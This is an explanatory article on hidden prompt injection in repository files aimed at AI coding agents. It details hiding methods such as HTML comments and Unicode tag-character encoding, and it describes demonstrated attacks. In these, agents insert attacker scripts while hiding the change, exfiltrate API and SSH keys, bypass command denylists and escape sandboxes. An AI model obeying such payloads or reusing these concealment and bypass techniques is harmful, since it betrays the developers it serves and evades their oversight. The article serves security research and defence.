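# Hidden prompt injection in repository files that hijacks AI coding assistants

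## How a coding agent reads a repository, and how text is hidden in it

Hidden prompt injection in repository files is an attack on AI coding assistants such as Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. The attacker writes instructions into a project's files in a form that people viewing the files don't see. An assistant that reads the files also receives the instructions and may carry them out. The security company Pillar Security demonstrated the attack on commercial products in March 2025 with a configuration file, and another security company, HiddenLayer, did so in July with a README, the page that introduces a project.

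A repository is the folder that holds a project's files and the history of their changes. Most developers manage it with the program Git, and many publish it on the hosting site GitHub. A coding agent is an AI assistant that reads those files, edits them and runs commands for a developer. Because it can run commands, injected instructions are more dangerous in a coding agent than in an ordinary chatbot, where they produce bad text that the user can still reject. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a coding agent acts with the developer's privileges on the developer's machine.

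### From clone to context

Developers often ask a coding agent to clone a project from GitHub (copy it onto their machine) and help set it up. HiddenLayer built its demonstration in *How Hidden Prompt Injections Can Hijack AI Code Assistants Like Cursor* (Schulz, Yeung and Bonner, 2025) around this request because it is so common. The agent runs the clone command, opens the README to find the installation steps, and starts following them.

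The model relies entirely on its context, which is all the text it receives before it answers, whoever wrote it. Schulz and colleagues inspected Cursor's context by routing its requests through a model connection they controlled. The context began with the system prompt, which is the vendor's standing instructions to the model. Next came the developer's operating system, the path of the working folder and a listing of its files. The developer's typed request followed, between tags marking it as such. The names of the project's files were therefore in the context before the agent had opened any of them. A filename alone can be enough for an attack, as Liu and colleagues show by listing a flaw in another editor, Windsurf, through which instructions in a filename led to data theft.

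Coding agents load some files automatically, including rules files, which tell an agent how to behave in a project. A rules file might specify which naming conventions to use, how to run the tests and what never to touch. Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues (2026) collected 12,110 of these files for *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects*, all in an older Cursor format that Cursor declared legacy in February 2025. The median file was about 3 kilobytes long. Developers had never changed 67% of the files after creating them, and 96% had only one contributor each. Most came from small one-person projects, so the figures are weak evidence about large companies, but they suggest that few people go back to a rules file once it is in place.

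The products look for such files in different places and load them at different times. The table is based on Cursor's *Rules* and on product documentation from GitHub and Anthropic, which makes Claude Code.

| Product | Rules file in the project | When the text enters the context |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Files in `.cursor/rules`, or `AGENTS.md` | Depending on the rule's settings: in every chat, when a matching file is in use, when the agent judges the rule relevant, or when the developer names it |
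| GitHub Copilot | `copilot-instructions.md`; also `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` or `GEMINI.md` | Automatically, with the developer's requests |
| Claude Code | `CLAUDE.md`, or by default `AGENTS.md` where there is no `CLAUDE.md` | At the start of a session for the current folder and those above it; for a subfolder, once the agent works on a file there |

Cursor places an applied rule at the start of the model's context. It can also import rules from any GitHub repository the developer can access and keep them in sync. Developers also share rules files through public collections. Pillar's report *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) observes that developers tend to treat these files as harmless configuration and rarely vet them.

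The remaining files, such as the README, the source code and a list of dependencies, enter the context when the agent opens them during the task. In ordinary use, opening one of these files can also cause an instruction file to load automatically. Suppose the developer starts Claude Code in a general projects folder, has it clone the new repository into a subfolder, and asks for the setup steps. The clone's `CLAUDE.md` did not exist at launch, but when the agent opens the README, Claude Code also loads the `CLAUDE.md` in the same folder, which contains standing instructions written by a stranger.

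### Why the model cannot tell instructions from data

A language model takes in its whole context as one sequence of tokens, which are small pieces of text. That sequence includes both the developer's request and the README. Liu and colleagues trace the problem to the lack of a structural boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content, like the one a database can keep between a command and the values a user typed in.

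Model makers try to create the missing boundary through training. Schulz and colleagues describe the usual scheme, the instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user and both outrank documents and tool results. Models learn to follow this hierarchy as a tendency, and it can fail. Schulz and colleagues bypassed it in Cursor by imitating the tags that marked the developer's request, so that the model treated text from a README as something the developer had typed.

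Even a model that ranked its sources perfectly would have difficulty with repository files, because they legitimately contain instructions. The setup section of a README consists largely of commands to run, and the developer has just asked the agent to follow them. A rules file exists only to steer the agent. An attacker therefore does not need to tell the agent to ignore all previous instructions. Liu and colleagues note that an attacker can use neutral wording to present the unwanted action as a routine debugging step, which the agent may mistake for another project requirement.

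In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else, so that the model serves the attacker. These instructions are called the payload. The attack is "indirect" because the attacker never talks to the model.

The kind of text determines who can attack whom. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026), a large survey of GitHub, contrasts READMEs with issues, which are the bug reports and requests that people file on a project's page. A project's maintainers write its README and visitors' agents read it, so a malicious README harms visitors. Anyone with an account can file an issue, and the maintainers' own agents read it, so the likely victim is the project. Rules files are like READMEs in this respect, except that an outsider can propose a change to one and a maintainer may accept it without reading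 it.

### The hiding methods

Hidden text is text that a model receives when it reads a raw file but that a person viewing the file does not see. Whether text is hidden therefore depends on how the person views the file. GitHub shows a README as a formatted page, while a code editor shows the file's characters, which are also what the agent receives. Each hiding method exploits a particular gap between what is stored and what is shown, so a method that works in one view may fail in another.

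**HTML comments** are the simplest way to hide text. A README is written in Markdown, a formatting language that also accepts HTML, the markup language of web pages. Browsers don't display text between HTML's comment markers, so it is invisible on GitHub. It is still visible in an editor that shows the raw file, so the method works against developers who judge a project by its web page. Schulz and colleagues used it in their README because it was the easiest option, and it is also by far the most common method in Nakibly and Babo's survey.

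Whether the agent receives an HTML comment can depend on how the file is loaded. Claude Code strips block-level comments from a `CLAUDE.md` that it loads automatically, so maintainers can leave notes for each other without using up context. The comments remain when the agent opens the same file with its reading tool.

**Unicode tag characters** also hide text in the editor. Unicode is the standard that gives every character a number, called its code point, written in base 16 after "U+". The block from U+E0000 to U+E007F mirrors ASCII, the older set of basic English letters, digits and punctuation. Its designers meant it for labelling the language of a text, but its accepted use today is in flag emoji such as Scotland's. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) reports that virtually no font draws these characters, and that several leading models were found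 in 2024 to read and follow text written in them.

The encoding is a single addition. To hide a letter, take its ASCII code and add it to U+E0000. The word "run" comes out like this:

| Letter | ASCII code (base 16) | Tag character |
|---|---|---|
| r | 72 | U+E0072 |
| u | 75 | U+E0075 |
| n | 6E | U+E006E |

Subtracting E0000 from each code point recovers the word. A space has the code 20 and becomes U+E0020, so whole sentences can be encoded without loss. The characters are invisible on screen, though each takes up four bytes in UTF-8.

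Pillar's own report on the attack contains a live but harmless example. Its reference list cites a web page about a tool for making such text. The page's title looks ordinary to a person, but a string of invisible tag characters follows the last visible word. The string begins with U+E0061, U+E006E, U+E0064, which spell "and", and continues with a request for twenty emoji and a joke about getting hacked. Karliner does not mention it. Someone could have copied it along with the title, since copying text also copies its invisible characters.

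**Zero-width characters** take up no width on the screen but have legitimate uses in typesetting. One marks a place where a line may break, and others control whether neighbouring letters join, which Persian and several Indian scripts need. *Unveiling Unicode's Unseen Underpinnings in Undermining Authorship Attribution* (2025) describes how two of them can represent the binary digits 0 and 1. The letter "r" is 01110010 in binary, so it takes eight invisible characters, and "run" takes 24, compared with three in tag characters. Another family, the variation selectors, normally selects between versions of a symbol but can also carry encoded bytes in much the same way.

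Karliner's description of text hidden with invisible Unicode as "fully readable by AI models" is too strong as a general statement. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models trivia questions with a second, invisible instruction to answer something else. Models that had neither a hint about the encoding nor a tool for running code followed the hidden instruction at most 1.1% of the time. With the tool but no hint, they followed it 0 to 11% of the time. With both, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction hidden in tag characters, usually after writing a few lines of code to decode it. GPT-5.2 almost never followed those, but it followed about 70% of instructions hidden in zero-width text. Newer models have since replaced these, and answering trivia questions is very different from coding. Still, an attack that uses invisible Unicode depends on which model reads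 it, whereas text in an HTML comment is plain English to all of them. Coding agents do routinely have the code-running tool that raised compliance in Graves's test.

**Bidirectional marks** change the order in which visible text appears. Unicode includes them so that Arabic or Hebrew can share a line with English. After a right-to-left override, the stored letters r, u, n appear as "nur", so a person reads "nur" while the model receives "run". These marks are easier to notice than the characters described above. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file to find which ones left no trace. It kept 130 and rejected the right-to-left override because that character disturbs the layout. The paper also warns that none of the 130 is sure to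 stay invisible in every program. A hex editor, which displays a file's raw bytes, exposes all of them.

**CSS hiding** uses the styling language of web pages to hide an element or shrink its text to zero size. GitHub strips out such styling, so the text is visible there, but the technique works on many sites that republish a project's README, such as package registries and documentation sites, and in the preview panes of some editors. **White LaTeX** uses the mathematical notation that GitHub supports to display words as a white formula, which blends into a white background. A reader with a dark theme should see it.

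An attacker chooses among these methods based on who looks at the file and where. Comments suit a README because people read it as a web page, which hides them. Developers open rules files in an editor, where a comment would show, so Karliner used invisible Unicode. At the time, GitHub's screens for reviewing proposed changes didn't show it either. That May, GitHub added a warning about hidden Unicode in files.

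### Three cases at the edge

The subject proper is a hidden instruction that works against the agent's user or owner. Some nearby cases meet only part of that description.

In their second attack, Schulz and colleagues left the malicious instructions visible in the README. This indirect prompt injection took over the agent just as a hidden payload would. The lack of concealment may matter little in practice, since a developer who lets an agent handle the setup may never read the README. Visible attacks are therefore still good evidence of what an agent will do once a payload reaches it.

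Hidden notes can also be harmless. The OpenHands projects put an invisible comment in the form that contributors fill in when they propose a change, telling AI agents to leave one section for the human. Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack if it tries to turn an agent against the people it works for, regardless of who wrote the text. By that test, the joke in Pillar's references is not an attack. Only one README in their survey used tag characters to instruct an agent. It told the agent to praise every change by a certain contributor and to keep the instruction secret. They class this as steering what an agent writes, not as an attack, though a user might reasonably object to the secrecy.

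The last case is an attack that bypasses the model. Hyrax's *GitSpawn* (2026) describes eight flaws in seven command-line coding agents, which the company Manifold Security disclosed on September 1, 2026. Git can speed up its work in a large repository by calling a helper program specified in the repository's own configuration file. The agents ran Git for their own bookkeeping when they opened a project, and Git started whatever program the file specified, before the developer had typed anything and outside the sandbox meant to contain the agent. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* adds that Claude Code, Cursor and Goose had released patches by then, while four of the eight flaws were still open. The model never read a payload, so training it to resist injected instructions would not have helped. The attacker has to deliver the whole folder,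 for instance as an archive, because Git writes a fresh configuration file on the developer's machine during an ordinary clone.

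## How a poisoned rules file or README takes control

### The Rules File Backdoor

On March 18, 2025, Pillar Security published an attack it calls the "Rules File Backdoor," which starts with a rules file that a developer might download. According to SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file*, the visible text in Pillar's example was an instruction to follow HTML5 best practices. Invisible Unicode characters in the same file contained a second instruction, to add a script from an outside website to the end of every file.

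Pillar's researchers then asked Cursor's agent for a simple HTML page. The rule entered the model's context along with the request, and the agent wrote the page with the attacker's script tag in it. The tag makes a visitor's browser fetch and run a program from an address the attacker controls, so the attacker can change what the program does after the page has gone live. The agent's reply to the developer did not mention the script. Pillar got the same result with GitHub Copilot.

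A model that reads a bare instruction to insert an unknown script may recognise an attack and refuse. Pillar therefore included a cover story that the script was a security requirement and part of company policy. Pillar also instructed the model not to mention the change, so that the developer wouldn't notice it. Karliner concludes that the attack leaves no trace in the chat history that would alert a security team.

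The script tag is visible in the generated file, however, and anyone who reads a short HTML page before accepting it can see an outside address they didn't ask for. The line would be easier to miss in a larger change, and Karliner lists subtler things an attacker could request through a rule, such as a weak encryption algorithm, a login check with a gap, or "debugging" code that sends passwords to an outsider. Pillar demonstrated only the script tag, with one video for each product, which shows that the attack can work but not how often.

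An instruction typed into a chat normally lasts only for that chat, but the agent reloads a rules file in later sessions throughout the life of the project, for every team member who has a copy. Anyone who forks the project, making a separate copy on GitHub to develop independently, usually copies the rules file too. Deleting the file later prevents new infections but doesn't remove the script from pages the agent has already written.

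The attacker needs to get the file into a project only once. They could share it on a developer forum, propose it as a contribution to a popular project, or include it in a starter template. Sun and colleagues found that developers seldom go back to a rules file, so a poisoned one could stay in place for a long time.

### The dispute over responsibility

Pillar reported the attack to Cursor on February 26, 2025. Cursor replied the next day that it was investigating, and on March 6 it said the risk was the users' responsibility. Pillar sent a fuller demonstration on March 7, and on March 8 Cursor repeated that this was not a vulnerability on its side. GitHub received Pillar's report on March 12 and replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.

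The vendors have a reasonable defense. A rules file exists to steer the agent, so an agent that follows one is working as designed. Anyone who can slip a poisoned rules file into a project could probably slip in malicious code too, and nobody expects the maker of an editor to vouch for the code that people open in it. The developer can also read the agent's work before using it. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (October 2026) makes a similar argument about a malicious `AGENTS.md` that the company found in a customer's Downloads folder. It concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows such a file is working as intended, like a browser that displays a phishing page.

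Pillar's case is that asking users to review a file is fair only if a review can reveal the problem. On GitHub's review screen, even a careful maintainer would have read a harmless sentence about HTML and approved it. But the vendors control the software that loads the rule into the context, and they could remove or flag invisible characters there. Karliner also points to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestions without enough checking. Vendors who rely on users to review everything are therefore selling a product that makes users less likely to review carefully.

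The vendors' argument is fairly strong for the generated code, which the developer can read, but weak for the rules file, whose dangerous part was invisible. GitHub (2025) eventually acted on such files, announcing on May 1, 2025, that its website would display a warning on any file containing hidden Unicode text. It referred readers to Pillar's research and advised them to open such a file in an editor that highlights the characters, such as Visual Studio Code, and check that they are necessary.

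The warning gave reviewers a clue they had lacked in March. But the characters remain in the file, and a developer who clones a project without viewing its files on the website never sees the warning. The warning is also specific to Unicode, so a payload in an HTML comment does not trigger it.

### HiddenLayer's attack through a README

In research on Cursor published on July 31, 2025, HiddenLayer targeted the developer's machine. Schulz and colleagues identify three ingredients that they argue an attacker could reuse against most agents.

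The imitated request tags made the model mistake text in the file for the user's request. They worked because Cursor did not remove the tags when they appeared in a file, and the researchers write that most systems leave such markers in.

**Tools that need no approval.** A tool is a function that the model can call, such as one that reads a file or runs a command. Much of Cursor's program was readable JavaScript, so the team could extract each tool's code and see which tools required the user's approval. The file-editing tool did, but most did not. An attacker can often learn which tools other agents have by asking the model.

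The attack needs a file that the victim will normally have the agent read. HiddenLayer chose the README, but Schulz and colleagues say that `SECURITY.md`, where projects usually explain how to report flaws, works just as well and may attract even less scrutiny.

Their first demonstration used Auto-Run, the Cursor setting that lets the agent run commands without asking first. Cursor leaves it off by default and shows a disclaimer to anyone who turns it on. At the time, users could also write a denylist of commands that still needed their approval. After reading the README during setup, the agent searched the victim's files for an API key, a password that lets a program use an online service. It then sent the key to the attacker using a command on the denylist.

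Cursor never asked for permission because its denylist check missed the forbidden command. The check split a combined command into parts and compared each part with the denylist, but it didn't recognise one standard way of nesting a command inside another, and the forbidden command was nested that way.

Backslash Security had independently found the same flaw. In *The Denylist Delusion* (2025), it reports four ways around the denylist and argues that no such list could be complete, since there are infinitely many ways to write the same command. Cursor at first replied that users should have listed more commands. Backslash objected that Cursor was encouraging people to rely on a control and then blaming them when it failed. Cursor eventually told Backslash that it would retire the denylist in version 1.3, which suggests that Cursor accepted the substance of the criticism.

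The second demonstration worked with Auto-Run off. It combined two tools that the agent could use in Cursor without approval. One could read files anywhere on the machine. The other drew diagrams in the chat window and could include images from any website in them. The agent read the victim's private SSH keys, which give access to servers and code-hosting accounts, and drew a diagram with an image whose web address contained the keys. When Cursor displayed the diagram, it requested the image from that address, which sent the keys to the attacker's server.

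Cursor required no approval for either tool because neither looks dangerous alone. The researchers deliberately left this attack's text visible.

Cursor patched the reported flaws in version 1.3, and Schulz and colleagues thank the company for responding quickly. Cursor had treated Pillar's report very differently four months earlier. A faulty command check is an ordinary software bug with a standard fix, but Pillar's attack relied on the agent following a rules file, as it is designed to do.

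The two companies' attacks also do different kinds of damage. Pillar's attack corrupts the code that the agent writes, so it harms the people who use the software, perhaps months later. A developer can still catch it by reading the code. HiddenLayer's attack acts on the developer's machine immediately. It doesn't have to change the project, so a code review would find nothing, and the keys may be gone before the developer notices. Protection against it depends on approval prompts and on limits to what the agent can read or send.

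The type of file does not determine the type of damage. Backslash describes a scenario in which a rules file leads an agent to install malware, and HiddenLayer's next demonstration used a README to corrupt code.

### A payload that copies itself

*Prompts Gone Viral* (Yeung, 2025) describes that demonstration, which HiddenLayer published on September 4 and named the "CopyPasta License" attack. The payload is again in a hidden comment in a README, but it is disguised as a software licence. According to the comment, the licence protects the project and requires a full copy of itself in every file the agent creates or edits.

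Real licences often require people to keep the licence text with the code. Yeung attributes part of the attack's success to this, because coding models give licensing high priority and readily comply. The payload also imitated the markers of a user's request, as in the July attack.

HiddenLayer put the payload in a template and asked Cursor to create a project from it. The agent inserted the attacker's line of code into the new project and wrote a new README with the entire payload in a hidden comment. Another agent that works from this README can repeat the process. In the test, the inserted line only contacted a HiddenLayer website, but an attacker could use it to add a backdoor or steal data.

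CopyPasta can spread further than an ordinary poisoned rules file because the agent copies it into new projects, while a person has to copy the rules file. Each step still requires a developer to use an agent on an infected project, and Yeung calls the spread semi-autonomous. An earlier self-copying attack, Morris II, targeted AI email assistants. Yeung argues that it was less of a threat in practice because people usually check emails before an assistant sends them and such assistants can do little except leak data; code that an agent writes, by contrast, is likely to run.

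The attack also has an obvious weakness, which Yeung acknowledges. It changes many files at once, so a developer who approves each edit has several chances to notice it. The agents Windsurf, Kiro and Aider also copied the payload, but some agents' interfaces show the user the comment as the agent writes it.

### Whether patches closed the route

Cursor has fixed many of the flaws that made these attacks possible. The history below draws on two entries in a public catalogue of software flaws, MITRE (2025) and MITRE's *Cursor* (2025); a US government record, NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*; HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025); and the security company Straiker's report *NomShub* (Vikkii and Rousseau, 2026). An allowlist, the opposite of a denylist, names the commands that may run without approval.

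| Weakness | Cursor version with the fix |
|---|---|
| Denylist missed forbidden commands | 1.3, which retired the denylist |
| Diagrams could send data out through images | 1.3, and again in 1.7 |
| Allowlist missed commands nested inside allowed ones | 2.0 |
| Allowlist missed some commands built into the shell | 2.3 |
| Command check and sandbox let the agent write outside the project | 3.0 |

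Cursor had to fix the diagram tool twice because the first repair left other ways to load an outside image. HiddenLayer found a way around the allowlist, which Backslash had recommended for the time being as safer than the denylist. It reported the flaw, which had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, on July 29, 2025, two days before publishing its research on the denylist. Cursor did not confirm a fix until November 5.

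Cursor responded to that report by saying that the allowlist is "best-effort, not a security boundary". It recommended using the sandbox on macOS, in which the operating system limits what the agent's commands can do. This is sounder in principle than an allowlist, because the limits apply however the attacker writes the command. But in January 2026, Straiker found that Cursor's sandbox allowed commands to write anywhere in the user's home folder.

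That discovery became part of NomShub. Vikkii and Rousseau added a false setup guide to the README of an ordinary template for web services, and had a user ask Cursor to set up the template. The agent treated the guide as part of the project's documentation and followed it. First it changed a file in the user's home folder that runs whenever a new terminal opens. Cursor's command check did not catch this because it tracked separate programs and ignored commands that the shell carries out itself. Cursor had addressed a similar gap in version 2.3.

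The agent then started a remote-access program that comes with Cursor and sent the attacker the code needed to authorise a connection. After that, the attacker could reconnect to the machine without the README. The program is genuine and properly signed, so security software is unlikely to flag it.

SecurityWeek's *Cursor AI Vulnerability Exposed Developer Devices* reports Straiker's claim that the attack requires no action from the user beyond opening the repository. This is a slight exaggeration, since in Vikkii and Rousseau's own account the user also asks for the project to be set up, though almost any user of a template would do that. Straiker reported the attack on February 2, 2026. Cursor acknowledged it on April 1 and released version 3.0 the next day.

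Less than two months later, another README attack on Cursor worked without the old flaws or a sandbox escape. *Stealing Environment Keys from Cursor IDE with a Malicious README* (Odson and Morris, 2026) describes a test by 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme. The victim gave Cursor a link to a repository whose README presented a series of commands as the solution to an error. The agent listed the computer's environment variables, settings where developers often store keys, and picked out an API key. It then opened a web address containing the key, and the attacker's server recorded the visit.

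Cursor normally asks before running a new command, and the user can approve it once or add it to the allowlist. On Windows, Cursor often wraps simple commands in a call to PowerShell, a command-line program. When a user adds one of these to the allowlist, Cursor saves only the wrapper, so any later command in the same wrapper runs without a prompt. Odson and Morris believe that a large share of users have allowlisted the wrapper, because approving harmless commands all day is tedious, but this is a guess.

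Their claim that there is no single bug to patch is too strong for the wrapper, which Cursor could presumably change to remember the whole command. It applies better to the model, because many different wordings can lead a model to take the same harmful action, and training it to resist the known ones leaves it vulnerable to the rest. An agent is open to data theft whenever it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally, a combination known as the "lethal trifecta". A coding agent that helps set up strangers' projects usually has all three.

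Patching individual flaws has therefore not closed this route of attack. The patches helped by removing specific ways of getting data out or escaping from the project, which forced attackers to find new ones. But from July 2025 to May 2026, researchers kept getting in the same way, through a README that the agent read and obeyed. The problem also extends beyond Cursor. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) covers a later demonstration by 0DIN in which a clean-looking repository exposed Claude Code users to similar risks. The evidence is biased because the companies behind these tests sell security products and publish their successes.

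The dispute over responsibility has continued. In July 2026 Manifold Security reported that a cloned repository could make Cursor's command-line agent run any command before the developer had said whether they trusted the project. The agent took the command from a configuration file without involving the model, so this was not a prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* (2026) reports that Cursor shipped a fix within three days and then closed the report as having no security impact. One reason Cursor gave was that the victim has to clone or open an attacker's repository.

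Manifold replied that cloning repositories is what the product is for. Cursor's position is also hard to defend because NomShub required the victim to open an attacker's repository too, yet Cursor rated that sandbox escape as high severity and paid Straiker a bounty. The classification matters to users because Cursor published no security advisory for Manifold's finding, so people still running the old version may not learn that they need to update.

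## How often hidden instructions are tried, and how often they work

Pillar and HiddenLayer ran their attacks on their own test machines, so their demonstrations don't show how many people attempt real attacks. The best evidence comes from Nakibly and Babo, who searched GitHub for hidden text addressed to AI agents.

### A census of hidden text on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo collected every public issue and pull request (a proposed change to a project) created on GitHub from June to September 2026, about 95 million. They took roughly 47.6 million more items, including comments, from an archive of GitHub activity, with the earliest dating to August 2025. They also fetched the READMEs of the two million repositories with the most stars (GitHub's version of likes).

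Their software extracted text that GitHub stores but does not display. About 3.4% of the issues, pull requests and comments contained such text, mostly notes to human editors and markers left by tools. Language models picked out the text that seemed to address an AI. A further check removed text that GitHub had copied from a project's template, so that contributors who filled in the template would not appear to have hidden it. Reviewers then examined the remaining 5,251 items one by one.

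The researchers counted an instruction as an attack only if it targeted someone else's agent. A project that tells its own agent to skip an issue is configuring it, but an outsider who tells the same agent to skip a security check is attacking the project. The researchers excluded owners testing their own agents and people whose probes were clearly labelled as tests and could do no harm. They did count probes that sent data to a working collection service, since these could capture real secrets.

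| Purpose of the hidden text | Issues, pull requests and comments | Repositories with such a README |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 0 |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 80 |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | 23 |
| Attack | 43 | 4 |
| Total | 2,281 | 107 |

The first column of figures covers 142.7 million items, so there was about one attack for every 3.3 million.

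Most of the hidden text is benign. In one project, several agents divide the work by posting hidden claims on an issue. Each agent posts its claim, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread, and the agent with the earliest claim takes the task. Text that steers an agent's writing often contains preferences for code review, and 43 items are requests for a review in Japanese. Most of the restrictive text consists of instructions for contributors' agents to leave a section for the human or to identify themselves. A few projects set traps, such as a hidden request that any automated agent add robot emojis to the title.

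Hidden text addressed to AI rose from 7.0 to 15.4 items per million new issues and pull requests between June and September, almost entirely because more projects were using it to coordinate their agents. Attacks showed no clear trend. The growth in legitimate use could still help attackers, because anyone who can comment on a project can type a marker in the same format. Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers, in ten projects, that record an approval or a skipped check. They saw nobody forge a marker that a project actually used, but they did not examine whether the agents check who posted one.

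### What the attackers wanted

Of the 43 attacks in issues and pull requests, 19 tried to steal secrets, 16 tried to use the agent for an unrelated task, and eight tried to forge its verdict. One attack on Google's Gemini CLI project looked like an ordinary bug report about API keys. In a hidden comment, the attacker told the project's duplicate-finding agent that it was in maintenance mode and should copy its GitHub access token, in disguised form, to a place where a later step might publish it. The attacker had evidently read the project's setup first, because the comment named the agent's real command tool. Nine of the 43 attacks showed this kind of preparation.

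The average rate is a poor guide to any one project's risk. Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, and Gemini CLI alone received four. The total also includes some fairly mild cases. One account filed eleven of the attacks, all bait issues in its own repositories that told any agent taking the job to star and follow the account. Six attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that a payload ran, so some attackers may have been hunting for bug bounties.

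On November 10, 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, and only one of the attacked projects had removed the offending item. Closing an issue does not delete its text, so an agent can still read it.

The four README attacks are two distinct attacks, each duplicated in a renamed copy of the repository. In one, a project's lead developer hid an encoded instruction for language models to buy a cryptocurrency token. The other was an instruction for coding agents to download, launch and train a model without asking the user for confirmation. Nakibly and Babo count this as an attack because it removes a human check, but it could also be a developer's careless attempt at convenience. That leaves one clearly hostile README payload among two million popular repositories.

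Someone imitating HiddenLayer would be more likely to set up a new, obscure repository than to poison a famous one. Nakibly and Babo therefore scanned 250,000 READMEs from repositories created in one week in October 2026 and found no attacks. By the usual statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 83,000.

HTML comments carried the hidden text in 105 of the 107 READMEs. One README used CSS hiding, and one used invisible Unicode, which is common in demonstrations. Invisible characters appeared in 1,777 READMEs, but almost all had an innocent purpose. This comparison holds only for READMEs. In issues, pull requests and comments, the researchers looked only for HTML comments, so they would have missed a payload in Unicode tag characters.

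Nakibly and Babo did not scan rules files or source code. This is the largest gap in their results, which therefore can't be used to estimate how many projects contain a poisoned rules file like Pillar's. They also left out payloads written in plain sight. It is fair to say that attacks using hidden text in issues and READMEs are rare, but the results don't show that attacks are rare across the whole repository.

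### Poisoned rules files in the wild

Reports of malicious rules files describe individual cases. In October 2026, Forever Security reported a malicious `AGENTS.md` that it discovered when its software stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a known malicious package. The agent was following the file, which was in the Downloads folder, disguised as engineering notes. This is good evidence that someone outside a laboratory has written a payload for coding agents and that an agent acted on it.

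This is weaker evidence about repositories because the file was not in one and its text was not hidden. Nobody knows how the file reached the machine. Forever showed that a web page can save such a file to Downloads without a click, so it could have arrived that way. Forever also sells protection against this kind of attack.

Agent skills are similar to rules files: developers download these instruction files to teach an agent a particular task. In their 2026 article, Liu and colleagues cite a scan by the security company Snyk that found critical security issues in 13.4% of 3,984 skills from public registries. That is much higher than the rate of attacks on GitHub, but it covers several kinds of security problems, and the rate for injected instructions alone could be quite different. At the time, publishing a skill required little more than a text file and a week-old GitHub account, with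 no security review. Shared rules files can spread through similarly open collections, so they may be closer to skills than to the READMEs of popular projects.

### How often agents carry out a payload

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the injected action. Published rates range from zero to over 90%.

The most widely quoted success rates, 41% to 84%, come from *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a testing system called AIShellJack with 314 payloads, based on a public library of commands that companies use to test their defences. They removed giveaway words such as "adversary" and presented each action as a required debugging step. They then put the payloads into popular rules files, loaded each file into Cursor or GitHub Copilot with a real project, and asked the agent to refactor (reorganise) the code. Both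 products could run commands without approval, and AIShellJack recorded what they ran.

When Cursor chose its own model, it carried out 67% to 84% of the payloads, depending on the project. Copilot carried out fewer, 52% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 41% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 84% covers more than data theft. Payloads that only looked around the system worked 91% of the time, while those for exfiltration, of which there were only nine, worked 56% of the time. The scoring was also lenient because it counted partial matches with the expected command. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, about 90% of the counted successes had fully carried out the intended action.

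Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, tested an attack with a less conspicuous goal. Most programs import packages, ready-made components from a public registry. The attacker uses an injected rule to instruct the agent to replace a popular package with a lookalike that the attacker has uploaded. The program still works because the lookalike does the same job, but the lookalike also runs the attacker's code. The researchers used harmless lookalikes on a private registry.

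They found effective wording by automated search. A language model criticised the current instruction, proposed a strategy and wrote several new versions. A simulated coding agent then tried each version on sample tasks, and the best ones went into the next round. The score counted mentions of the lookalike anywhere in the agent's work, including its reasoning, so the search could build on near misses that a check of the finished code would have recorded as failures.

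The resulting instruction led agents running on five open models to import the lookalike package in 79% of tasks on average, compared with 15% for a standard handwritten attack. An instruction developed on one open model also worked on commercial products without having been tried on them before. Cursor imported the lookalike in 69% to 98% of tasks, depending on the package, and Claude Code in 31% to 59%. Those tasks involved writing a new file. When agents had to change several files in an existing project, the average fell to 19%, although this was based on only 43 tasks. Since developers often use coding agents on existing projects, the lower figure may be more relevant to everyday work.

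Forever tested planted instruction files on OpenAI's agent Codex and on Claude Code. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts, and that Claude Code followed a malicious file about half the time. These figures are a poor comparison of the two products because the files were different. Codex received the real attacker's file, usually with a harmless program that opened a calculator in place of the malware. Claude Code received a file written by Forever, with instructions to change settings so that the user's login token would be sent to an attacker's server.

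Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks they had found on five models from late 2026. Each model acted as the kind of agent the attacker had targeted, and the researchers recorded the commands it requested but never ran them. They also showed each model the same item without the hidden comment, and counted an attack as successful only if the comment caused the model to perform the injected action.

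GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, carried out eight of the 43 attacks, or 19%. The other four carried out none. Seven of the eight successes were against agents that sort incoming issues, a job for which projects are likely to choose a cheap, fast model. Claude Opus 5.5's zero is slightly less reassuring than it looks, because the model gave no answer in 22 of the 43 runs, which blocks the attack but also leaves the legitimate job undone. In six runs it still gave no answer after the researchers removed the hidden text, so something in the visible text may have triggered those refusals.

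*IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026), a benchmark by researchers at Concordia University, reports a higher figure for issues, with a headline attack success rate of 79%. The researchers turned six issues from two real projects into 696 malicious variants.

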